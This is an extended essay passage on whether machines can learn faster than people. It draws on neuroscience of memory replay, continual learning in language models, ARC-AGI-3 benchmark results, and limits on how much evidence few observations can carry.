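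The neocortex is the slow store. It represents similar things with overlapping patterns, so changing its connections to reflect the Mill Street burst also changes what the dispatcher expects of other old iron pipes. This lets her generalize, but a large change to fit one burst could ruin what the same connections held about plastic pipes or summer leaks.

Replay links the two stores. While the dispatcher rests or sleeps, her hippocampus reactivates the Mill Street pattern many times, mixed with patterns from other days. Each time, her neocortex adjusts its connections slightly, and after enough repetitions it can produce the right expectation without the hippocampus. This would explain how Molaison kept his childhood memories after losing much of his hippocampus.

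McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small simulated neural network that had learned facts about a few plants, birds and fish. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of the other animals deteriorated, a problem AI researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly and forgot very little. The network ran on a computer, so slow neurons can't explain this tradeoff.

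There is also a statistical reason to learn in small steps. Suppose the dispatcher wants to know what share of bursts during a freeze are in iron pipes, and revises her estimate w after each burst by the rule

w ← w + ε(x − w),

where x is 1 if the pipe was iron and 0 otherwise, and ε is the size of the step. Let the true share be 70%. With ε = 0.5, she covers nine-tenths of the distance from her first guess to the truth in about four bursts, on average. But her estimate then keeps jumping around and is typically off by 26 percentage points. With ε = 0.02 she needs about 114 bursts to get equally close on average, but her typical error eventually falls to 5 points. She could do a little better by simply averaging all the bursts she has seen, which gives the same accuracy after 99. Unless she already knows something about pipes, no method will reliably get her there after ten. A faster brain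 wouldn't change this, because the delay is a number of bursts and not a number of seconds.

Experiments on rats support the idea that replay helps learning. As a rat runs through a maze, different cells in its hippocampus fire in different places. When it sleeps afterwards, some of these cells fire again in the same order, up to about 20 times faster. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the brief bursts of activity in which much of this replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses at different moments.

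The brain may also combine fast and slow learning in a different pair of systems from the one McClelland and colleagues described. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, quickly learns rough predictions that support slower, more refined learning in the neocortex.

Later work showed that the slow store can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats which had spent weeks learning where to find different flavours of food could learn two new locations in a single trial. Damaging the hippocampus two days later did not erase the new memories. McClelland showed in 2013 that a simulated network like the one in the penguin experiment can also learn new facts quickly if they fit what it has already learned. An experienced dispatcher might therefore learn about a new kind of valve overnight, but need months to learn that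 the company's whole theory of pipe failure was wrong. A machine would face less of this delay the more it had already learned about the subject.

### Running the same replay faster

All of this is compatible with the argument from faster learning. If a learner has to mix new lessons with old ones, a machine can do the mixing on faster hardware. Suppose it has dealt with 12 faults a day for ten years and reviews all 43,800 every night. A person who spent one second on each would need about 12 hours, while a machine that processed a thousand a second would need about 44 seconds. The machine could also keep exact records of the old cases, and one copy could answer calls while another trained.

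This is a good reply to the objection from complementary learning systems, which explains why a learner should mix old and new information but not why the mixing should take weeks. The brain already replays experiences faster than they happened, so the mixing probably takes weeks for other reasons, such as the time neurons need to stabilize their connections and the limited hours of sleep.

A machine might avoid the slow store by keeping every case and searching through them whenever a new fault came in. It would then need a way to identify the old cases that resembled the new one, using features such as the pipe's age and the temperature but usually not the street name. Learning which features matter takes many cases, and the slow store supplies this kind of general knowledge.

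In the toy model, faster replay raises p, the number of observations a learner can work through per day, so a machine wouldn't need most of the nights that human learning takes. But faster replay does not reduce N, the number of observations the learner needs. The machine would still need about 99 bursts to estimate the share that occur in iron pipes, and if only a few pipes burst in each freeze, one copy in one city might wait several winters for them.

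### Does a narrow channel make people think better?

Neil Lawrence gives a different reason to think a human limitation may be useful. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, a high estimate that *Artificial Stupidity* attributes to Bostrom, and speech carries 39 bits per second, a person can perform more than 10¹⁵ operations for each bit they say. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second and sending 10¹² bits per second would have a factor of only 1,000. People can therefore think for a long time about each thing they say, and have to choose what is worth saying. Lawrence believes this forces them to build abstractions.

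Some experiments that Xie and Alanwar review support him. When researchers pass an artificial language along a chain of learners, the learners start building words from reusable parts only if the language has to be both compact and able to express many different things. A narrow channel between people requires roughly the same of a language. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise notes that language has to compress experience because it carries much less information.

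But there is evidence that minds can form abstractions without a narrow channel to other minds. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs that contain a person can do the same with photographs they haven't seen before. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about what others are thinking, though this is weaker evidence because they had language when they learned algebra. Xie and Alanwar also separate two facts that Lawrence's argument treats as one. People need a shared code because their minds are separate, and would need one even if they thought much faster. The slowness of human thought only explains why that code is so compressed.

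Lawrence may still be right that the narrow channel improved human abstractions. But engineers could give a machine a narrow channel without giving it slow neurons, for example by allowing its copies to exchange only short summaries. They could also make it predict a great deal with a limited number of internal connections, which would push it to find general rules.

### Which delays a machine would escape

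The delays in human learning fall into three groups.

| Delay | Rough size in people | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, recognizing and moving | Less than a second per event | Biological hardware |
| Reading | Ten seconds for a short report, hours for a manual | Biological hardware |
| Making proteins to stabilize synapses | Hours | Biological hardware |
| Mixing new lessons with old ones | Nights to weeks | Any learner whose knowledge shares connections, but a machine could do it faster |
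| Averaging over varied cases | About 100 bursts in the example | Any learner without relevant prior knowledge |
| Practising a physical skill | Weeks to years | Partly biological; any learner with a body needs some trial and error |
| Handling one deliberate task at a time | A few bits to perhaps 100 bits per second | Not yet classified |
| Sleep | About a third of each day | Not yet classified; replay may be only one of its functions |
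| Compressing thoughts for other people | Unknown | Not yet classified |

Physical skills are in two groups because of Jiang's point about pianists. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another's brain wouldn't transfer the skill, because the skill depends on hand size, muscle strength and how each brain has learned to correct errors. Identical robots would avoid much of this difficulty. One would still have to learn by making mistakes on a real piano or a good simulation, but the rest could copy what it learned.

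The second premise is therefore only partly true. Biology accounts for most of the hours people spend learning from an observation, but it doesn't explain why they need so many observations. The unclassified delays could change this assessment. If people handle one task at a time because a single body needs consistent instructions, a robot dispatcher that also repaired the pipes might need a similar limit, although a hundred copies that only answered calls would not.

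## How well AI systems learn from new experience

Language models don't have the biological delays of human learning, since they need neither sleep nor new proteins to retain what they learn. If biology were all that slowed learning down, they should already be learning new jobs faster than people do, and in some settings they are. But the usual way of building them has its own delay, and months often pass between when a model encounters new information and when it can retain it.

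### One fact, two routes

A new fact can enter a language model's context or its weights. The context is the text, images and other input available to the model while it works. The weights are the numbers in its network that training adjusts, and they hold its lasting knowledge.

Suppose a crew reports that the valve on Mill Street closes anticlockwise. Nearly every other valve in the city closes clockwise, so a machine dispatcher would get this one wrong without the report.

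The report first enters the context. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network calculates two lists of numbers, a key used for matching and a value that holds the information to retrieve. When a later question mentions Mill Street, the network compares it with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match. The machine can answer correctly within a second or so of reading the report. It can also reason with the fact, for example by suggesting that someone check the other valves the same contractor fitted.

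None of this changes the weights. When the session ends, the software discards the keys and values, so in a new session on Wednesday the crew gets the instruction to turn the valve clockwise. In the same way, Patel's writing assistant lost what it had learned about his taste in prose.

The simplest remedy is to write the fact down outside the model. Before each new session, or whenever a fault report comes in, a search program copies the most relevant saved notes into the context, a process called retrieval. This preserves the fact without changing the model's weights, but the search has to find the right note. If a resident phones to complain that water is still pouring past the old mill an hour after the crew shut it off, the program has to connect the complaint with a note about which way a valve turns. The machine must also have identified the fact as worth writing down on Tuesday.

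To get the fact into the weights, engineers have to train the model on it. They show the model the sentence and have it predict each word. When the model predicts "clockwise" but the text has "anticlockwise", the training program calculates which small change to each weight would have made the right word more likely. The program makes all those changes at once and repeats the process.

Training a model on the bare text of a passage teaches it surprisingly little. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model with 7 billion weights on short encyclopedia passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. Before the training, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly from what it already knew. Afterwards it answered 33.5%. Their method, called SEAL, has the model write out things that follow from the passage and then train on what it wrote. The model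 learns by trial and error which kinds of rewriting help. This raised the score to 47.0%, a real gain, but the model still missed more than half of the questions.

A fact in a model's weights can also be less usable than the same fact in its context. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that ran from B to A. An AI dispatcher trained only on "the Mill Street valve closes anticlockwise" might correctly say which way that valve closes but be unable to say which valve closes anticlockwise. It could answer both questions if the sentence were in its context. Lessons therefore last longer in the weights, but a model is better at applying them to other situations when they are in the context.

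### Why new training damages old knowledge

Training on the valve can also damage what the model learned earlier. The penguin experiment showed this catastrophic forgetting in a small network, and a little algebra shows why it happens.

Imagine a very simple model that scores how urgent a fault is by adding up one weight for each feature the fault has. Write x for the list of features, with 1 for each that is present and 0 for each that is absent, so that the score is w · x. If the score for a new case is too low by e, training changes the weights by

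w ← w + ε e x(new),

and the score of any old case therefore changes by

ε × e × (x(old) · x(new)).

The last factor is the number of features the two cases share. Suppose the new case is an iron pipe beside a hospital on a freezing night, and its score is 0.6 too low. With ε = 1/3, each of the three weights rises by 0.2, which makes the new score exactly right. An old case with an iron pipe in a farm lane on a freezing night shares two of these features, so its score rises by 0.4. This is generalization if iron pipes in the cold are more urgent than the old weights implied, but if only the hospital mattered, the change makes a correct score wrong. The new case alone doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these two possibilities.

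Mixing in old examples, as the brain seems to do when it replays memories, corrects the farm lane's score before the damage builds up. This still works for language models, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Several newer methods try to avoid these requirements.

One approach is to reduce the overlap. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, used a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which any given piece of text activates only a few. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they changed all the weights and 71% when they used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods.

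Another approach uses a model's ability to learn from its context to improve how it learns in its weights. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a copy of the model with an expert's example in its context teaches a copy without it. The student practises on its own attempts until they match what the teacher would have done. The researchers reported that this taught new skills and facts better than ordinary training on the examples and caused much less forgetting. An earlier paper by Shenfeld and two colleagues suggests why the model forgets less. The more that training shifted a model's answers on the new task, the more it forgot elsewhere, and practising on its own attempts keeps the shift small.

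These results make it hard to argue that neural networks can't learn continually, but they don't yet show a model learning a job for a year. Lin's experiment used a model with just over a billion weights and about a thousand facts. When Zweiger's team had a SEAL model learn one passage after another, it gradually lost the earlier ones. A deployed dispatcher would need thousands of updates in a row, and an 11% loss would be ruinous if it recurred with each batch.

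### Reading speed and retention

The 100,000-word manual that takes a person about seven hours comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, and a model can take that into its context in seconds or, on slower hardware, minutes. Holding it there is expensive. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and in each it keeps a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number that makes

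2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 328,000 bytes

for every token, or about 43 gigabytes for the manual. The manual as a plain text file would take up well under one megabyte, and the model's own weights take up 140 gigabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but this cost is one reason why developers limit the length of the context.

The context limit matters more for full records of experience than for short reports. Several current models accept a context of a million tokens. A 40-word fault report is about 50 tokens, so that context would hold more than four years of reports at 12 a day. But a full record of handling a fault, with the phone calls, the maps, the machine's own reasoning and the eventual result, might easily run to 5,000 tokens. At that length, the context would fill in about 17 days, after 200 faults, which is slightly fewer than the 240 that a competent dispatcher needs to have seen.

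Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, warns against treating a long context as memory. A context holds a limited set of observations supplied to the system. A system with memory must also determine what to keep, revise, compress or forget once those observations are gone, and recognize a place when it returns there.

A model's weights have ample room for new knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies in 2024 and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold 140 billion bits. The manual contains about half a million bits, at the 5 bits per word used for the fault reports. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per weight only after seeing each fact about a thousand times in training. With a hundred exposures, they stored about half as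 much. Larger models memorize faster, so the best current ones probably need fewer repetitions. Even so, a model that reads thousands of times faster than a person has to read the same thing over and over to remember it.

In the toy model, faster reading raises p. Repetition doesn't raise N, because the machine can reread one fault report a hundred times without waiting for a hundred faults. Rereading takes computing time, which can be bought. So the need for repetition is a smaller obstacle to the argument from faster learning than forgetting is.

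### Learning an unfamiliar game

Games give a cleaner test of learning than jobs do, because experimenters can choose games the learner has never played and count every move. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen alone, but it needed about 38 days of play for each. By 2021 EfficientZero, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, could beat the typical score of a human tester after two hours of play per game. It did this by learning to predict what would happen in the game and practising partly on those predictions. It learned each game by changing its weights, and it started each new game from scratch.

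DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) learned new tasks quickly, but the learning did not last. DeepMind trained it on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, then froze its weights and gave it unfamiliar tasks. It worked out what to do within a few attempts, in about the time people needed. What it learned about a new task was held only in its context.

The most informative current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It is meant to measure AGI in his sense, the efficient learning of new skills. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to experiment to find out what the coloured shapes do and what counts as winning, then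 use this on later levels that combine several rules. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the game waits between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

Each move that affects the game counts as one action. Thinking doesn't count, however long it takes. If people needed h actions for a level and the machine needed a, the machine's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a ceiling on h/a of 1.15. Here h comes from the middle performer among the people who completed the level. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A machine that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. The squaring makes blind trial and error almost worthless, since a player who takes ten times as many actions as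 a person gets 1% for the level.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. After a rescoring in April, the models that ARC Prize tested at the March release all had scores of 0.50% or less. A model would get 0.50% if it finished only the first level of each five-level game and took nearly four times as many actions as people. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both of those newer models. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

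| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score on the games held back from the public |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Astra, run at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games.

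On these games, machines now seem to learn from fewer observations than people, but the action counts include both actions used to find out the rules and actions used to carry out a plan. Astra may use fewer actions than people partly because it plans better once it knows the rules, working through many possible sequences before acting. People could do this too, but they were paid by the session and seem to have spent about ten minutes on each game.

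ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones in the table. So Astra scores well above a typical member of the public on this test.

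A more serious doubt is that Astra may have practised on similar games. The foundation released 25 games for anyone to play, and a developer could generate thousands like them and train a model on them. In its *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation says it suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3, given one of those older puzzles as a grid of numbers, correctly named the colour each number stands for without being told. To guard against a repeat, the designers made the private games different from the public ones. Astra is therefore unlikely to have seen close copies of the private games, but it could still have had a lot of practice at working out the rules of small grid worlds. People also arrive with years of practice at ordinary games, so this wouldn't disqualify the result, but it would mean that Astra might learn less efficiently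 in settings less like its training.

Commercial games provide a little evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. The training data presumably included a lot about the first game in the series, which many human players would also have read a lot about.

ARC-AGI-3 also requires little perception, so it tests only part of the claim that an AGI can learn from perception whatever a person can. A real dispatcher's robot would have to work out from blurry camera footage which way a half-buried valve turns. Sminchisescu argues that this kind of perception remains unsolved. In his example, recognizing a door doesn't establish whether it swings or slides, or whether it is blocked. He also describes cumulative learning through exploration and feedback as comparatively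 underdeveloped.

### What the two harnesses change

Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses. What differed was how much of its earlier work it could still see.

Under the Standard harness, a model receives the game and any notes it has kept from earlier moves. The harness discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply, so Astra developed its own compact notation for keeping notes. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Another listed which mechanisms to lengthen and shorten, and in what order.

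The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the software summarizes it (OpenAI calls this compaction), and play continues from the summary. According to ARC Prize, Astra also finished faster with this harness. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens because it didn't have to work out the game again at every turn.

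The effect is clearest when one varies how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A model that keeps its earlier reasoning scores almost perfectly no matter how much it thinks per move. Without that reasoning, more thinking per move helps, but even the maximum leaves the model more than 30 points behind. This supports part of the argument from faster learning, since Astra now retains enough within a session to learn in fewer actions than people do. It also undermines another part, because more processing alone isn't enough to reach that speed.

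OpenAI had found the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on compaction. The second setup also cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize itself ran the later comparison on Astra and found a gap in the same direction.

Critics see the higher score as inflated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. This criticism seems unfair to the harness as ARC Prize describes it. Keeping and summarizing the model's reasoning gives it no hints about any particular game, and human players also keep their thoughts between moves. Some other harnesses do give hints. With one that researchers had built around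 a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In that case, people had done much of the learning and put the results into the software.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard score because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This seems reasonable, since deciding what to write down is part of learning from experience. Astra did much worse when it depended on its own notes, which suggests that it doesn't yet do this reliably.

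Good notes can greatly improve a model's performance. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, tested Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, and it used a third as many tokens with the notes. This is a vendor's own result, and the notes may simply have given away the solutions if they described the same games Gemini played. The result does at least show that what one model learns in its context can be kept after the session and help a different model.

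Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses tests that kind of retention. They carry notes or reasoning through a single game, but the model's weights don't change from one game to the next. A person who had played 50 of these games would presumably be better at the fifty-first, but the scores can't show whether Astra would be. The scores also don't show that Astra learns cheaply. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 a game if it played each one once, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 a game. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

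### Speed with nothing kept

The test in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure lasting retention separately from speed. The paper defines an AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57 in all, with 3 out of 10 for speed and 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new things from recent experience and retain them.

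A machine that can read a book in seconds scores only 3 out of 10 for speed. The category includes reading, writing and arithmetic, but also reaction time, spotting small differences between images and moving a mouse pointer. Much of this depends on how quickly a model handles pictures or sounds and on how well its developers have connected it to a screen. The low score is consistent with the claim that machines process text much faster than people, but it counts against assuming that fast chips make a system fast at everything.

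GPT-5's zero for memory is more informative. The category covers linking previously unrelated things, remembering the gist of stories and events, and recalling something word for word after a delay. Fourati's reanalysis of the scores lists GPT-5 at zero on all three. The model could do some of these things while the material was in its context, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory, where GPT-5 got 4 out of 10.

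They also scored GPT-4, which was released in 2023. From GPT-4 to the newer model, on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and working memory from 2 to 4, while speed stayed at 3 and long-term storage at 0. This suggests that the abilities a fast learner needs had not been improving together.

A newer system would probably do better. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to improve on GPT-5's scores, especially for memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act and keep records, but he has no measurement of this. He still considers AI worse than almost everyone at learning from experience that exceeds its context. In August 2026, the summary on Hendrycks and colleagues' website gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original figures. How a 2026 model with good notes should score depends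 partly on whether using notes counts as remembering. We would hesitate to say that a person remembered something if they had to look it up in a diary, though we might well employ someone who worked that way.

When an AGI score weights abilities equally, great speed can partly make up for poor retention. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and zero for long-term storage would still get nine points towards being an AGI. He thinks such a system would lack something essential to general intelligence.

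The water company shows why this is more than a quarrel about scoring. Suppose the machine adds r faults' worth of experience each day but carries only a fraction q of its existing knowledge over to the next. Its stock of useful experience K then follows

K(tomorrow) = q × K(today) + r,

and levels off at r / (1 − q). With 12 faults a day and nine-tenths of its knowledge surviving each night, the stock levels off at 120. The machine never reaches the 240 it needs, however fast it thinks, because it forgets old faults as fast as new ones come in. It has to keep more than 95% a day to become competent at all. A dispatcher that starts every morning with an empty context has q = 0 and stays at 12.

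Notes and retrieval raise q a good deal for facts like the direction of a valve. They are less reliable for a feel for which pipes will fail next, which is hard to write down. Training the weights could in principle preserve both, and the methods of Lin, Zweiger and Shenfeld aim to do this without losing what was there before. Until such a method works over thousands of updates, a machine can learn faster than a person within a session and still have learned less about the job after a year. So far, then, the third premise, that a machine would learn more per day than a person, holds only when the day's experience fits into the machine's context or notes.

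## How much can be learned from few observations

Even if engineers solve the problem of retention, so that the machine keeps everything it learns, what it learns still depends on its observations. If a very intelligent dispatcher could learn the lessons of 240 faults from the first three, N in the toy model would be tiny, and it would hardly matter that the city has only 12 faults a day. The argument's fourth premise, that the world supplies informative perceptions fast enough, therefore depends partly on how much a learner can learn from each one.

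### The third frame of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a great deal can be learned from very little is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (May 2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, for about a month and a half. People record 4,194,304 bits and work out that they form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the leading automaton theories. Humanity eventually outwits the senders, who think far more slowly.

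Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, which revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis predicted what happened. If it watched a falling apple through a webcam, he says, it would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He doesn't claim that three frames would confirm the theory, only that it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

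In a more modest version, a wiki summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a large team of physicists and cryptographers deduces something like constant acceleration from one or two frames. Even this is a little optimistic, because measuring an acceleration takes three positions. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If the camera locates the apple to within a millimetre each time, the error on that difference is about 2.4 millimetres, so three frames would give the acceleration to within roughly 22%.

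titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 to a stronger version of the claim. On this version, the machine would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its list after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might only have meant that the machine would think of the equations. But a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations too, and titotal thinks what matters is whether the machine could do anything with them.

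titotal grants that the first few frames would teach the machine a lot. Two could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could show that motion isn't always steady. After that, the returns diminish quickly, and the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The frames might even count against Newton. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, so a machine that had never heard of the Earth would have little reason to think that masses attract. It would have to imagine something out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

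The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If they floated freely for ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 nanometres. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation leaves out the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts. The evidence for Einstein over Newton took even more work, and came from small irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of an eclipse, in which the Sun bent starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

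### Counting bits of evidence

Yudkowsky and titotal agree that a given amount of data can rule out only a limited number of possibilities. Suppose someone has left one of a water company's 1,024 valves shut, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A pressure reading at the right point shows which half of the network contains it, and the next reading halves what remains. A dispatcher can find the valve with ten readings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. After six readings, 16 valves are left, and even the cleverest possible dispatcher has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the right one.

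In general, singling out one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses takes at least k bits of relevant evidence. A set of n yes-or-no observations has only 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so a learner that bases its conclusion on them can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. If n is smaller than k, there are fewer possible conclusions than hypotheses, and the learner's chance of being right is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. More computation can help the learner draw better conclusions from the observations, but it can't increase the number of possible outcomes.

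Real evidence usually supplies less than one bit per answer. If each pressure reading is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only about 0.53 bits, and finding the valve reliably takes at least 19 readings. A second copy of the same reading adds nothing, and neither does any amount of evidence about something unrelated. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by another pseudonymous author, gives the example of someone with three siblings who tells you that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence could work out the sex of the third from that.

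When two theories A and B aren't equally likely to begin with, the rule for updating is

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true) / (probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same frames, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were, however long the machine thinks.

A system can still learn something through computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that standard information theory gives misleading answers about learning partly because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power, who would already know everything that follows from what they have seen. A limited observer can gain useful information by working out those consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It didn't need to see human games because the rules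 determine which moves are good. But the dispatcher has to take readings, because nothing it knows determines which valve is shut.

### How much evidence is in the apple

How much evidence could a falling apple provide for general relativity over Newton's theory? When something falls from a height h, the relativistic corrections are of order gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre,

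gh/c² = 9.8 × 1 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The same formula gives the difference in rate between two clocks at different heights. It agrees with the figure of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁹ per millimetre in *Resolving the gravitational redshift within a millimeter atomic sample* (Bothwell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021). The trajectory can also be checked. Ashby (2017), in *Relativistic Theory of the Falling Retroreflector Gravimeter*, derives a formula for the height of a falling object, timed by a clock that falls with it. For an object dropped from rest, the correction is four-thirds of gh/c², which over one metre changes the distance fallen by less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

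Now suppose that one image fixes the apple's position to one part in a thousand, which is one millimetre here. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of n measurements has a typical error of 10⁻³/√n. Getting this down to 10⁻¹⁶ takes

n = (10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁶)² = 10²⁶ measurements.

At 30 images a second, that is about 10¹⁷ years of video, millions of times the age of the universe. On average, each image supplies about 10⁻²⁶ bits of evidence for the correct theory over its rival, even though the image file may contain millions of bits.

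Two much larger effects show how far out of reach the correction is.

| Effect | Size over a one-metre fall | Images needed to average the error down to this size |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity weakening with height | 5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 4 × 10⁸, or about five months of video |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 3 × 10⁻¹² m | 10¹⁷ |
| Relativistic correction | 10⁻¹⁶ m | 10²⁶ |

These estimates overstate what could be learned from the webcam, because some real errors don't average out. Ashby studied an instrument that measures gravity by dropping a glass reflector in a vacuum and tracking it with a laser. He analysed 5,000 drops twice, once allowing for the time the light spends inside the glass and once ignoring it. The two values of g differed by several parts in a billion. Ignoring this time causes the same error on every drop, so more drops wouldn't correct it.

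The estimates also assume that the machine already understands everything else about the fall. The effects of gravity's weakening with height and of the relativistic correction both grow with the fourth power of the time since release. Unless the machine knew the rate of weakening to within a few parts in a billion, it could attribute the whole relativistic correction to a slight error in that rate. Even 10²⁶ images of the same fall might then not be enough to distinguish the two effects.

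A suitable instrument makes the problem manageable. Bothwell and colleagues compared how fast strontium atoms ticked at different heights within a sample about a millimetre tall. Over ten days, they measured a fractional difference of 9.8 × 10⁻²⁰ per millimetre, with an uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰, which fits the prediction. This effect is about a thousand times smaller than the one for a metre's fall.

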